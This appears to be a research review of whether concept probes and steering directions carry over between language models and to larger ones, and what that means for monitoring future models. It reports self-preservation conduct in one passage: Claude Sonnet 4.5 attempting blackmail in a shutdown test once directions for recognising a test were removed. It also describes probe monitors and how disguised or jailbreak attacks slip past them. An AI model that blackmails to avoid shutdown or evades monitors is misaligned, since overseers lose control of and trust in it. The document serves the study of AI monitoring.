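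The evidence from mKNN has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* extended the test from 1,024 image–caption pairs to about a million and found that agreement between models tracked language performance less closely. With k fixed, agreement also fell sharply. A lighthouse's ten nearest neighbours might be any coastal scenes in a set of a thousand images, but in a set of a million they might all be lighthouses, so agreement depends on which lighthouses each model places nearest. *Back into Plato's Cave* concludes that the shared structure is coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that enlarging the set at fixed k makes each neighbourhood smaller, which explains at least part of the drop. The ten nearest items are about 1% of the smaller set but only 0.001% of the larger one.

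Both could be right, since a stricter test will produce lower scores and may also show that the models' representations match only on broad categories. That would be enough to transfer a distinction such as coasts versus mountains, but might not be enough for a finer one, such as what is true versus what people commonly believe.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) raises the further difficulty that CKA and mKNN differ in more than scale. CKA depends on the size of the similarities, while mKNN depends only on their order. The models might therefore agree on order but disagree on distances throughout the space. A score that ranks the similarities between all items, near and far, would help distinguish this from convergence that is only local.

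### The arrangement of concepts in different language models

Language models should resemble each other more than they resemble vision models, because they all learn from text. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the permutation correction and a version of CKA without the bias from width. When they compared how models arrange words within the same sentence, the CKA at matching relative depths was above 0.7 for most pairs. It was much lower when they scrambled the contexts or compared language models with older word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to appear near. So the models share more than simple statistics about which words occur together.

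This is consistent with the result for images and captions. Two language models can have similar global geometry even if a language model and a vision model don't. A high average similarity also doesn't imply that similarity rises with size.

Hu and colleagues also looked for such a rise. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: …") and in others that emphasised, for example, sensory properties or typical situations. For each word, they subtracted the activation in the neutral sentence from the activation in the other sentences to get its displacement. They compared the pattern of displacements in each model with the pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the set.

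A model's similarity to Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but at only 0.31 with its parameter count. A second measure of similarity, which compares the main directions of variation, correlated at 0.81 with MMLU score and 0.67 with parameter count. Hu and colleagues conclude that the shared geometry follows capability more closely than size.

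Capability may not predict similarity better than size does, because only 16 models besides the reference had exam scores. If those models are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for the CKA correlations overlap, at about 0.5 to 0.9 for capability and −0.2 to 0.7 for size. Five of the 16 are also from the same family as the reference, Qwen2.5, and have high exam scores for their size. For example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.2, while the larger Llama-2-13B scored 54.8. These five could resemble the reference because of shared training data, which would look like an effect of capability. Repeating the analysis without the Qwen2.5 models, or with a reference from another family, would test this.

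In a further test, Hu and colleagues predicted how context would displace a new word in one model from relations measured in another:

predicted displacement = Σ sⱼ·φⱼ / Σ |sⱼ|.

Here φⱼ is the displacement of a known word j in the target model, and sⱼ is the cosine between the displacements of word j and the new word in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions for three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters were clearly better than those with shuffled weights. The method still requires measuring the known words' displacements in the target model, so it can only extend those measurements to new words.

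### Concept vectors with the same relations and different words

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) compared labelled concept directions across models. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as admitting an error versus hiding it, then computed a difference-in-means direction for each contrast in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

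A concept's direction has different coordinates in each model, but one can compare its cosines with the directions for other concepts. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the direction for warmth has a cosine of 0.94 with empathy and 0.85 with care, while its median cosine with the other concepts is 0.16. Scherbakov and colleagues listed each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and computed the rank correlation between the lists from different models. The median correlation was 0.987. Even "exact closed-form solution", one of the least consistent concepts, had a correlation of 0.868.

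But the same concept promotes mostly different words in each model. Scherbakov and colleagues applied each model's unembedding to its concept directions and compared the 20 highest-scoring words. The overlap was 0.028, or about one shared word in 20, compared with 0.001 expected by chance. For the concept of speculation, the words included "dream" in Qwen, "depending" in Llama and "imagination" in Gemma. The low overlap shows that one model's word list is a poor guide to another's, but not that the concepts have different meanings. Differences in vocabulary and the use of the final unembedding to read middle-layer directions probably both lower the overlap.

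The high agreement could depend partly on the stories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that activations depend on the input data as well as the model, so the models alone are unlikely to explain why their activations are similar. All three models read the same stories, and a classifier based only on word counts could distinguish the two sides of a contrast with a median AUROC of 0.986. If stories about warmth and empathy use similar words, any model that represents those words would have similar directions for the two concepts.

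Scherbakov and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing the 60 most distinctive words in ten contrasts. Eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, so those eight don't depend on the replaced words alone. Computing the same list of cosines from word counts would show how much of the agreement between models could be due to the texts.

The models may also agree mainly on broad distinctions. Six broad directions account for 64% of the squared length of the concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, and the same six appear in the other two models. The largest separates trust and cooperation from sabotage and exploitation. Models that agreed on these six but differed in finer details could still have highly correlated lists. All three models have 8 to 9 billion parameters, so the experiment cannot show whether the agreement increases with size.

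### Mapping a direction from a small model to a larger one

A direction from one model may not transfer to another, even if the models belong to the same family and their representations have similar relations to one another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen2.5-7B model with a cat-related trait generated number data, which was then used to train other "student" models. The trait's frequency rose from 2% to 68% in students that started from the same 7B model. In Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, it changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. One explanation is that the numbers encode a direction that only a model with the same coordinates can learn.

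Translating a direction requires a map between the two activation spaces. Researchers run the same text through both models and fit

h_large ≈ A·h_small + p,

where A is a matrix and p a constant vector. A difference-in-means direction v from the small model then becomes Av in the large one. The constant p cancels, because it would be added to both class averages.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted such a map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B using ten million tokens of text. Steering the 9B model with a mapped direction for mentioning dogs made it write about dogs. On multiple-choice questions about how a model behaves, the results of steering with mapped directions correlated highly with the results of using directions computed in the 9B model itself. A mapped refusal direction also had much the same effect as the 9B model's own.

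The correlation on multiple-choice questions is weaker evidence than it appears, because Bello and colleagues correlated the final preference for one answer rather than the change due to steering. At a steering strength of zero, the two sets of answers are identical, so the correlation is 1 for any direction. At low strengths, even a useless direction would give a high correlation. The error between the two sets was also low for most tasks, but comparing the changes would be a better test. Bello and colleagues also kept the constant p when mapping directions, which adds the same irrelevant vector to every concept.

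As a second argument, they fitted a linear map from the 9B model's 16,384 sparse autoencoder feature directions to the 2B model's. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices. But if each feature direction has length 1, as is usual, the matrix of 2B features has a norm of √16,384 = 128. Even if the features were unrelated, a fit with 3,584 free weights per column would explain about 22% of the squared norm and leave an error of 113, so the reported error is about what chance would produce. The random matrices may have had larger errors only because their rows were longer. The steering results are better evidence for a linear relation between the models.

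*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models mostly affected the 8B model much as its own directions did. This required the models' unembeddings to have similar orientations. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports that mapping refusal directions from Llama-3.2-1B succeeded in 89% of cases in a 3B Llama model and 84% in an 8B one, but only 20% in a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and 29% in a 3B one. A simpler method that matched layers by relative depth succeeded in about 2% of cases in the two Llama models but 52% in the 1.5B Qwen model.

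*VERS* (2026) tests the largest jump in size, applying a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to larger Qwen3 models. The direction shortened their reasoning and reduced their expressions of doubt at every size up to 235 billion parameters. The researchers chose a separate steering strength for each model, aiming for about the same reduction in tokens as in the 1.7B model. The direction therefore still works in a model more than a hundred times larger, but because of this tuning, the result can't show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

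*VERS* also tested whether a tool trained to describe the small model's activations in words could describe those of larger models. After mapping, the tool worked only partly, and its descriptions contained little information specific to the larger model. Steering requires the mapping to preserve only one direction, whereas a full description requires it to preserve all the relevant ones. If a larger model has learned concepts that the smaller one lacks, a tool trained on the smaller model cannot describe them.

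The advantage of mapping directions between models from different families is uncertain. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal on all 20 ordered pairs of five models. Translated directions produced the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of translated directions was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Even the target model's own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so the test had little ability to distinguish good translations from bad ones.

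None of these results shows that mapping works better for larger targets. In the refusal test, the success rate was slightly lower in the 8B Llama model than in the 3B one, and it differed far more between families than between sizes. Testing the effect of size would require mapping the same directions from one small model into several larger members of its family, then dividing each mapped direction's effect by that of the target's own direction, each at its best strength.

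Mapping in the opposite direction could help explain why probes generalise better in some larger models. Probes need a different rule from steering directions, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) sets out. If M maps the small model's activations into the large model's space, a probe with weights w in the large model scores the small model's activation h as

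w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h,

so its weights in the small model are Mᵀw. One could fit M on ordinary text and apply a truth probe from Llama-2-13B to Llama-2-7B, where probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones for all six topics. If the mapped probe classified negated statements correctly, the smaller model would already contain a usable general direction that its own probes had missed. If it failed while still classifying plain statements correctly, that would be evidence that the larger model represents truth more abstractly.

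## What the trend implies for stronger models

Researchers can map a probe from one existing model to another and check whether it works. Expectations about a model that nobody has built yet have to come from an inference. The optimistic inference has four premises:

1. In the models studied so far, linear probes read concepts such as truth more accurately, and transfer to more topics, when the model is stronger.
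2. The model's greater strength causes this improvement, rather than the measurement or some other difference between the models.
3. The relationship continues beyond the strongest model studied.
4. People will use the probes on text that resembles the test data in the ways that matter.

If all four hold, probes should work at least as well in stronger models.

The evidence for the first premise varies by concept. Truth probes transferred better to negated statements in stronger Llama models, but sentiment probes did about equally well at every size from 1 to 8 billion parameters. A flat trend is not a problem for someone who only wants a working monitor, because if a probe is 90% accurate at every size, the best guess for the next model is also 90%. The trend matters most for concepts that current probes detect unreliably, such as lying.

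The sceptical inference starts from other parts of the evidence:

1. The trend differs between concepts and model families, and sometimes disappears or reverses when researchers change the prompts, the layer or the units.
2. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in their data and later training, which can make probes better or worse.
3. A probe that works on familiar text may rely on a feature that fails on unfamiliar text.

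Sceptics conclude that success in current models is weak evidence about a stronger model until someone tests probes on that model.

### The method, the direction and the finding

Whether the two sides disagree depends on what they expect to carry over to a new model. The method carries over if researchers can train a working probe on the new model. The direction carries over if a probe or steering vector from the old model still works. The finding carries over if a general statement, such as "truth is linearly readable across topics", is also true of the new model.

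A probing method and its finding can carry over perfectly to a new model even when the old probe's direction does not. Suppose the new model represents everything as the old one did, except that a rotation R turns each activation h into Rh. If the old probe had weights w, a probe with weights Rw gives every statement its old score, because (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h. But at width 8,192, the cosine between w and Rw is typically only about 0.01 for a random rotation, so the old direction is useless in the new model without a map between the two spaces.

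To show that probing still works on stronger models, researchers have to retrain probes on each new model and test them on held-out text, including kinds of text absent from the training data. The probes don't have to improve with model size. To show that a particular direction carries over, researchers have to fit a map between the two models on ordinary text, then compare the mapped direction with the new model's own. They have done this for a few directions, mostly within one model family. The finding that larger models represent concepts more linearly and abstractly needs the broadest evidence, from several model families and generations, using both linear and nonlinear probes and tests on topics left out of training.

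Retraining a probe also requires labels. People can label requests for help with a cyberattack, but they can't label a stronger model's answers when they have no way to check them. To detect errors in those answers, researchers would have to train a probe on statements they can check and rely on it to transfer to the rest. That requires the new model to represent truth abstractly enough for the same probe to work on both. A monitor for harmful requests may not need this, because researchers can retrain it on labeled requests.

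Billa used the logit lens to predict which concepts would respond to steering in the Pythia models, and found it more informative in larger models. The correlation between the lens's accuracy and the steering effect rose from 0.42 in the model with 160 million parameters to 0.86 in the one with 6.9 billion. Part of this rise may be because steering had very little effect in the smallest model, which left little variation to predict.

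### Five doublings beyond 14 billion parameters

The corrected steering results for Qwen3 give an idea of how uncertain a numerical forecast is. Wu and colleagues estimated a slope of +0.31 per doubling of parameters, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Their largest model in this analysis had 14 billion parameters, so five more doublings lead to 14 × 2⁵ = 448 billion. If the trend stays linear in doublings, the expected change is

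5 × 0.31 = +1.55,

with an interval from 5 × (−0.11) = −0.55 to 5 × 0.73 = +3.65.

The average effect in the 14B model was 13.1, so this is a change of between −4% and +28%. Even on these terms, the data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a useful improvement.

The interval is also too narrow for a forecast, because it treats the five models as fixed. An ordinary regression on their average effects allows for differences between models. Its 95% interval for a single new model is

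ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/5 + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where ŷ is the predicted effect, x is the base-2 logarithm of the new model's size, xᵢ are those of the five existing models and x̄ is their average. The models scatter around the line by s = 4.5, and t = 3.18 for five points. At 448 billion parameters, the last term under the root is 3.8, and the forecast is 14 ± 32. A negative effect would mean that steering made the wrong word more likely, so this forecast rules out almost nothing.

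Wu and colleagues' own reanalysis supports the same conclusion. With three test prompts per concept instead of six, they again found a slope of +0.31, but the interval ran from −2.87 to +4.05, eight times as wide as before. They attribute this to the smaller number of prompts, though halving the prompts should widen an interval by a factor of at most about 1.4.

Their 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model provides a first check on the extrapolation. The regression line predicts an effect of 12.9 for this model, but they measured 4.9. This error of 8, after little more than one doubling, is about five times the change the line predicts over five doublings. Some of the error may come from the coarser search for a steering strength in the 32B model.

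### Monitors for Gemini and Claude

Developers have already used probes on models much more capable than most of those in the scaling studies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google drew on the results for the monitors it runs on public versions of Gemini.

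The simplest probe in the study computes a linear score for each token and averages the scores over the prompt. After training on short prompts and conversations, it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks in very long prompts made up mostly of harmless code. Such a probe can fail because averaging dilutes the attack's score. If 20 tokens of a million-token prompt score +10 and the rest score −1, the average is still about −1.

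A linear probe can avoid this problem by combining the token scores differently. Kramár and colleagues also tried a running average,

Eⱼ = 0.5·s(xⱼ) + 0.5·Eⱼ₋₁,

and used its highest value anywhere in the prompt. In the example above, this value would be close to +10. Although they trained the linear scores in the same way, the probe now missed only 1.7% of the long attacks. So the linear signal for an attack survived in very long prompts, and the averaging had hidden it. The price was more false alarms, because a long prompt offers many chances for a few harmless tokens to score highly. This probe flagged 14% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the simple average, and 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

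The probe selected for further tests passes each activation through a small neural network and takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens. Trained without long prompts, it missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. The main experiments cover only one target model, so they show that probes can be useful in Gemini but not whether probes improve with model size.

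In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe has a weight for every entry of the activation at every layer. Roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 attempts to get around the model's safeguards got past the probe, which did almost as well as a separate classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes with access to fewer layers did worse. The full probe's success is therefore weaker evidence for a good direction at any one layer than its low error suggests.

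The researchers then used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as the first stage of a production system. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a fine-tuned classifier, and the whole system refused 0.05%. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability. This is good evidence that the method carried over from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, but it isn't evidence of a trend because the Sonnet 4.5 results come from a combined system under different tests.

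*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that classifiers fine-tuned from models of five sizes generally improved with size. These classifiers are complete language models that read the text directly, so the result shows that larger models classify text better, but not whether a linear probe works better on a larger model's activations.

### Directions for words the model could say

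There is a partial comparison by size in the work of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They studied the concepts that Claude models are ready to put into words, whether or not they do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works like the logit lens but first multiplies the activation by

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h,

the average effect of a small change in the activation on the final activations at the same and later tokens. The average covers a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to a single context. Multiplying the unembedding by J then gives a direction at each layer for every token in the vocabulary.

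The researchers used these directions to change unspoken steps in a model's reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, swapping produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

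This looks like an improvement from the smallest of the three models to the middle one, followed by a plateau. But with 50 questions, the 16-point difference has a 95% interval from about −3 to +35 points, assuming the results are independent. Haiku may also have answered fewer of the questions correctly. In another test, the researchers told models to think about a concept while copying unrelated text, and the concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. This may be partly because larger models follow instructions better. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the overall structure scales with model size.

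The experiments provide evidence of abstraction in a strong model, Sonnet 4.5, where the same direction often works for several tasks, though far from always. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China could change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did so at double strength.

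The directions also affected whether Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in a test where it faced being shut down. The model described the situation as a test in 71% of its responses. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", this fell to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model's representation of being in a test therefore influenced its behaviour, although this result involves only one model.

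Gurnee and colleagues split Sonnet 4.5's vectors for individual concepts into a part made up of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. This result is less encouraging for monitoring, because an ordinary probe could become very accurate by using the remainder, without tracking the part that controls what the model reports. Better probe accuracy in a future model would not by itself rule this out.

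The Jacobian lens has an advantage for comparing models of different sizes because researchers can compute it with the same formula in every model, whereas tools trained separately for each model may differ in quality. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports using cross-layer transcoders to replace the rhyme a model had planned. For rhymes in "-teen", the measured effect was 49.5-fold in Qwen3-0.6B and 16.4-fold in Qwen3-1.7B, although earlier work had found a rising trend from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one test on the smaller model, choosing a different transcoder feature changed the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The choice of feature can therefore affect the result far more than the difference between two models does.

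### Size and capability rise together

Sceptics can object that nobody has isolated the cause of the trend, since stronger models usually differ from weaker ones in size, data and later training at once. If better data caused the improvement in truth probes, a larger model trained on similar data might show no improvement.

An optimist can reply that a forecast doesn't need to identify the cause of the trend. Developers will probably keep improving size, data and training together, and the combination could keep producing more readable concepts, as it has so far. Separating parameter count from capability would then matter only for explaining the trend.

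This reply works only as long as the combination stays similar. It could fail for sycophantic lies, which Ying and colleagues' probes detected less well after post-training in both the 8B and the 70B Llama model. If developers put more of their effort into post-training, the next model could be both stronger and harder to probe for this kind of lie. Post-training may instead help with negated statements, since the post-trained 70B model in Bao and colleagues' study did slightly better on them than its base model. Each forecast should therefore cover a specific concept and state what type of training the new model will receive.

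### Finer distinctions

A stronger model may also represent distinctions that a weaker one does not, such as those between "true", "widely believed" and "what this user wants to hear", because it may need them to predict text or answer questions well. A probe trained on data where all three coincide might then track the wrong one. The decline in transfer between deception datasets in the largest Gemma 3 model would fit this explanation, though that evidence comes from a single model.

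However, new distinctions need not remove what the cases have in common. Suppose the direction for each kind of lie is g + sᵢ. The shared part g has length G. The specific part sᵢ has length S and is perpendicular to g and to the specific parts of all other kinds. A probe trained equally on k kinds finds g plus the average of their specific parts, and this average has length S/√k. If the true and false averages lie 2(g + sᵢ) apart, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives an error on a new kind of lie of about

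Φ(−G²/(σ√(G² + S²/k))).

The table uses G = 2σ.

| Length of the specific part | Kinds of lie in the training data | Error on a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| G/2 | 1 | 4% |
| 2G | 1 | 19% |
| 2G | 4 | 8% |
| 2G | 16 | 4% |

When the specific parts become four times as long, a probe trained on one kind of lie gets much worse, even though the shared part is unchanged. Training on 16 kinds brings the error back to its original level. This supports the optimists' reply that varied training data can compensate for finer distinctions, but the number of kinds needed grows with the square of S.

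If the shared part itself shrinks, training on varied lies helps much less. At G = σ/2, even a probe trained on unlimited kinds of lie would have a 31% error rate on a new kind. Results from probes trained on a single dataset, such as those for Gemma 3, don't show whether the shared part is smaller or the specific parts are larger. Researchers could find out by training probes on varied lies, testing them on a kind left out of training, and repeating this at several model sizes.

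### Fractured representations

The most general sceptical argument is that a model can perform well without well-organised representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) criticise the belief that representations improve as networks grow. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when the information behind one concept is split into separate, redundant pieces, and entangled when pieces that should be independent affect each other.

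Suppose a model has ten entries for truth, one for each of ten topics. An entry is +1 for true statements about its topic, −1 for false ones and 0 for statements about anything else. A probe that gives all ten entries the same weight separates true from false statements perfectly on all ten topics, just as it would if the model had a single entry for truth. If an eleventh topic has its own entry, which the probe doesn't use, every statement about that topic scores 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. Reversing the entry for geography changes only the model's answers about geography.

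A larger model of this type could have a hundred entries. A probe trained on all hundred topics would again be perfect, and the model would answer more questions correctly than the smaller one, but its representation of truth would be no more abstract. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) makes the more general point that two representations can match on everything researchers observe and still respond differently to interventions.

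Existing transfer results are evidence against complete fracture, in which every topic or kind of lie has its own unrelated direction. Probes should then perform at chance on topics or lies they weren't trained on. Truth probes trained on number comparisons also worked on statements about Spanish translations, and probes trained on several kinds of lie worked fairly well on a kind left out of training. Plausible wording may help explain the translation result, but it is less likely to explain the result for lies. However, Kumar, Clune and colleagues describe only a tendency toward fracture, and partial fracture would fit the many failures of transfer in the same models.

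Sonnet 4.5 may be partially fractured, holding the same information in separate forms for different tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote Spanish. However, they swapped the directions only at the tokens of the question, so the model could also have taken the language from the unchanged passage.

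None of this shows that fracture increases with size, and a forecast depends more on how fracture changes with size than on how much of it there is. If large models are fractured but less so than small ones, the optimistic trend can still be real. Fracture is also less of a problem for probing than for the claim that models represent concepts abstractly. Developers who can collect examples from every important topic can train a probe on all of them, and it may work well even if the topics don't share a common direction, though they would have no reason to trust it on a topic they had missed.

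### Tests for the next generation of models

Both sides expect a newly trained probe to reach high accuracy on familiar text, so that result would not settle the disagreement. A better test would compare a current model with its successor on questions both answer correctly, training the probes on the same amount of data and choosing layers by the same rule. Researchers should decide on the prompts and measures before seeing the new model's results.

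| Measurement in both models | Result that would support the optimists | Result that would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on several kinds of lie and tested on a kind left out | Equal or higher AUROC in the successor | A clear drop, even at the best layer |
| Nonlinear probe's score minus linear probe's | Small in both models, with high scores for both probes | A larger gap in the successor |
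| Cosine between truth directions for different topics | Higher in the successor | Lower, or unchanged while only the separation between classes grows |
| Current model's probe, mapped to the successor | Works on topics absent from its training data | Works only on the topics in its training data |
| Steering with each model's best layer and strength | Works in at least as many new tasks | Works in fewer new tasks |
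| Probe scores for answers that people can check only later | As accurate as on answers they could already check | Close to chance |

The last comparison is closest to the intended use of truth probes. For example, researchers could record a probe's classifications of a model's answers to open mathematical questions and score them once someone finds a proof. A probe that tracks what people already believe should fail this test, even if it does well on every familiar topic.

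Results from a single new model would still be weak evidence for either side, as the 32B Qwen3 model shows. The strongest support for the optimistic view would be repeated success across models from several developers, including post-trained ones. Repeated failure in models shown to answer the questions correctly would be strong evidence against it, because missing knowledge could not explain the failure.
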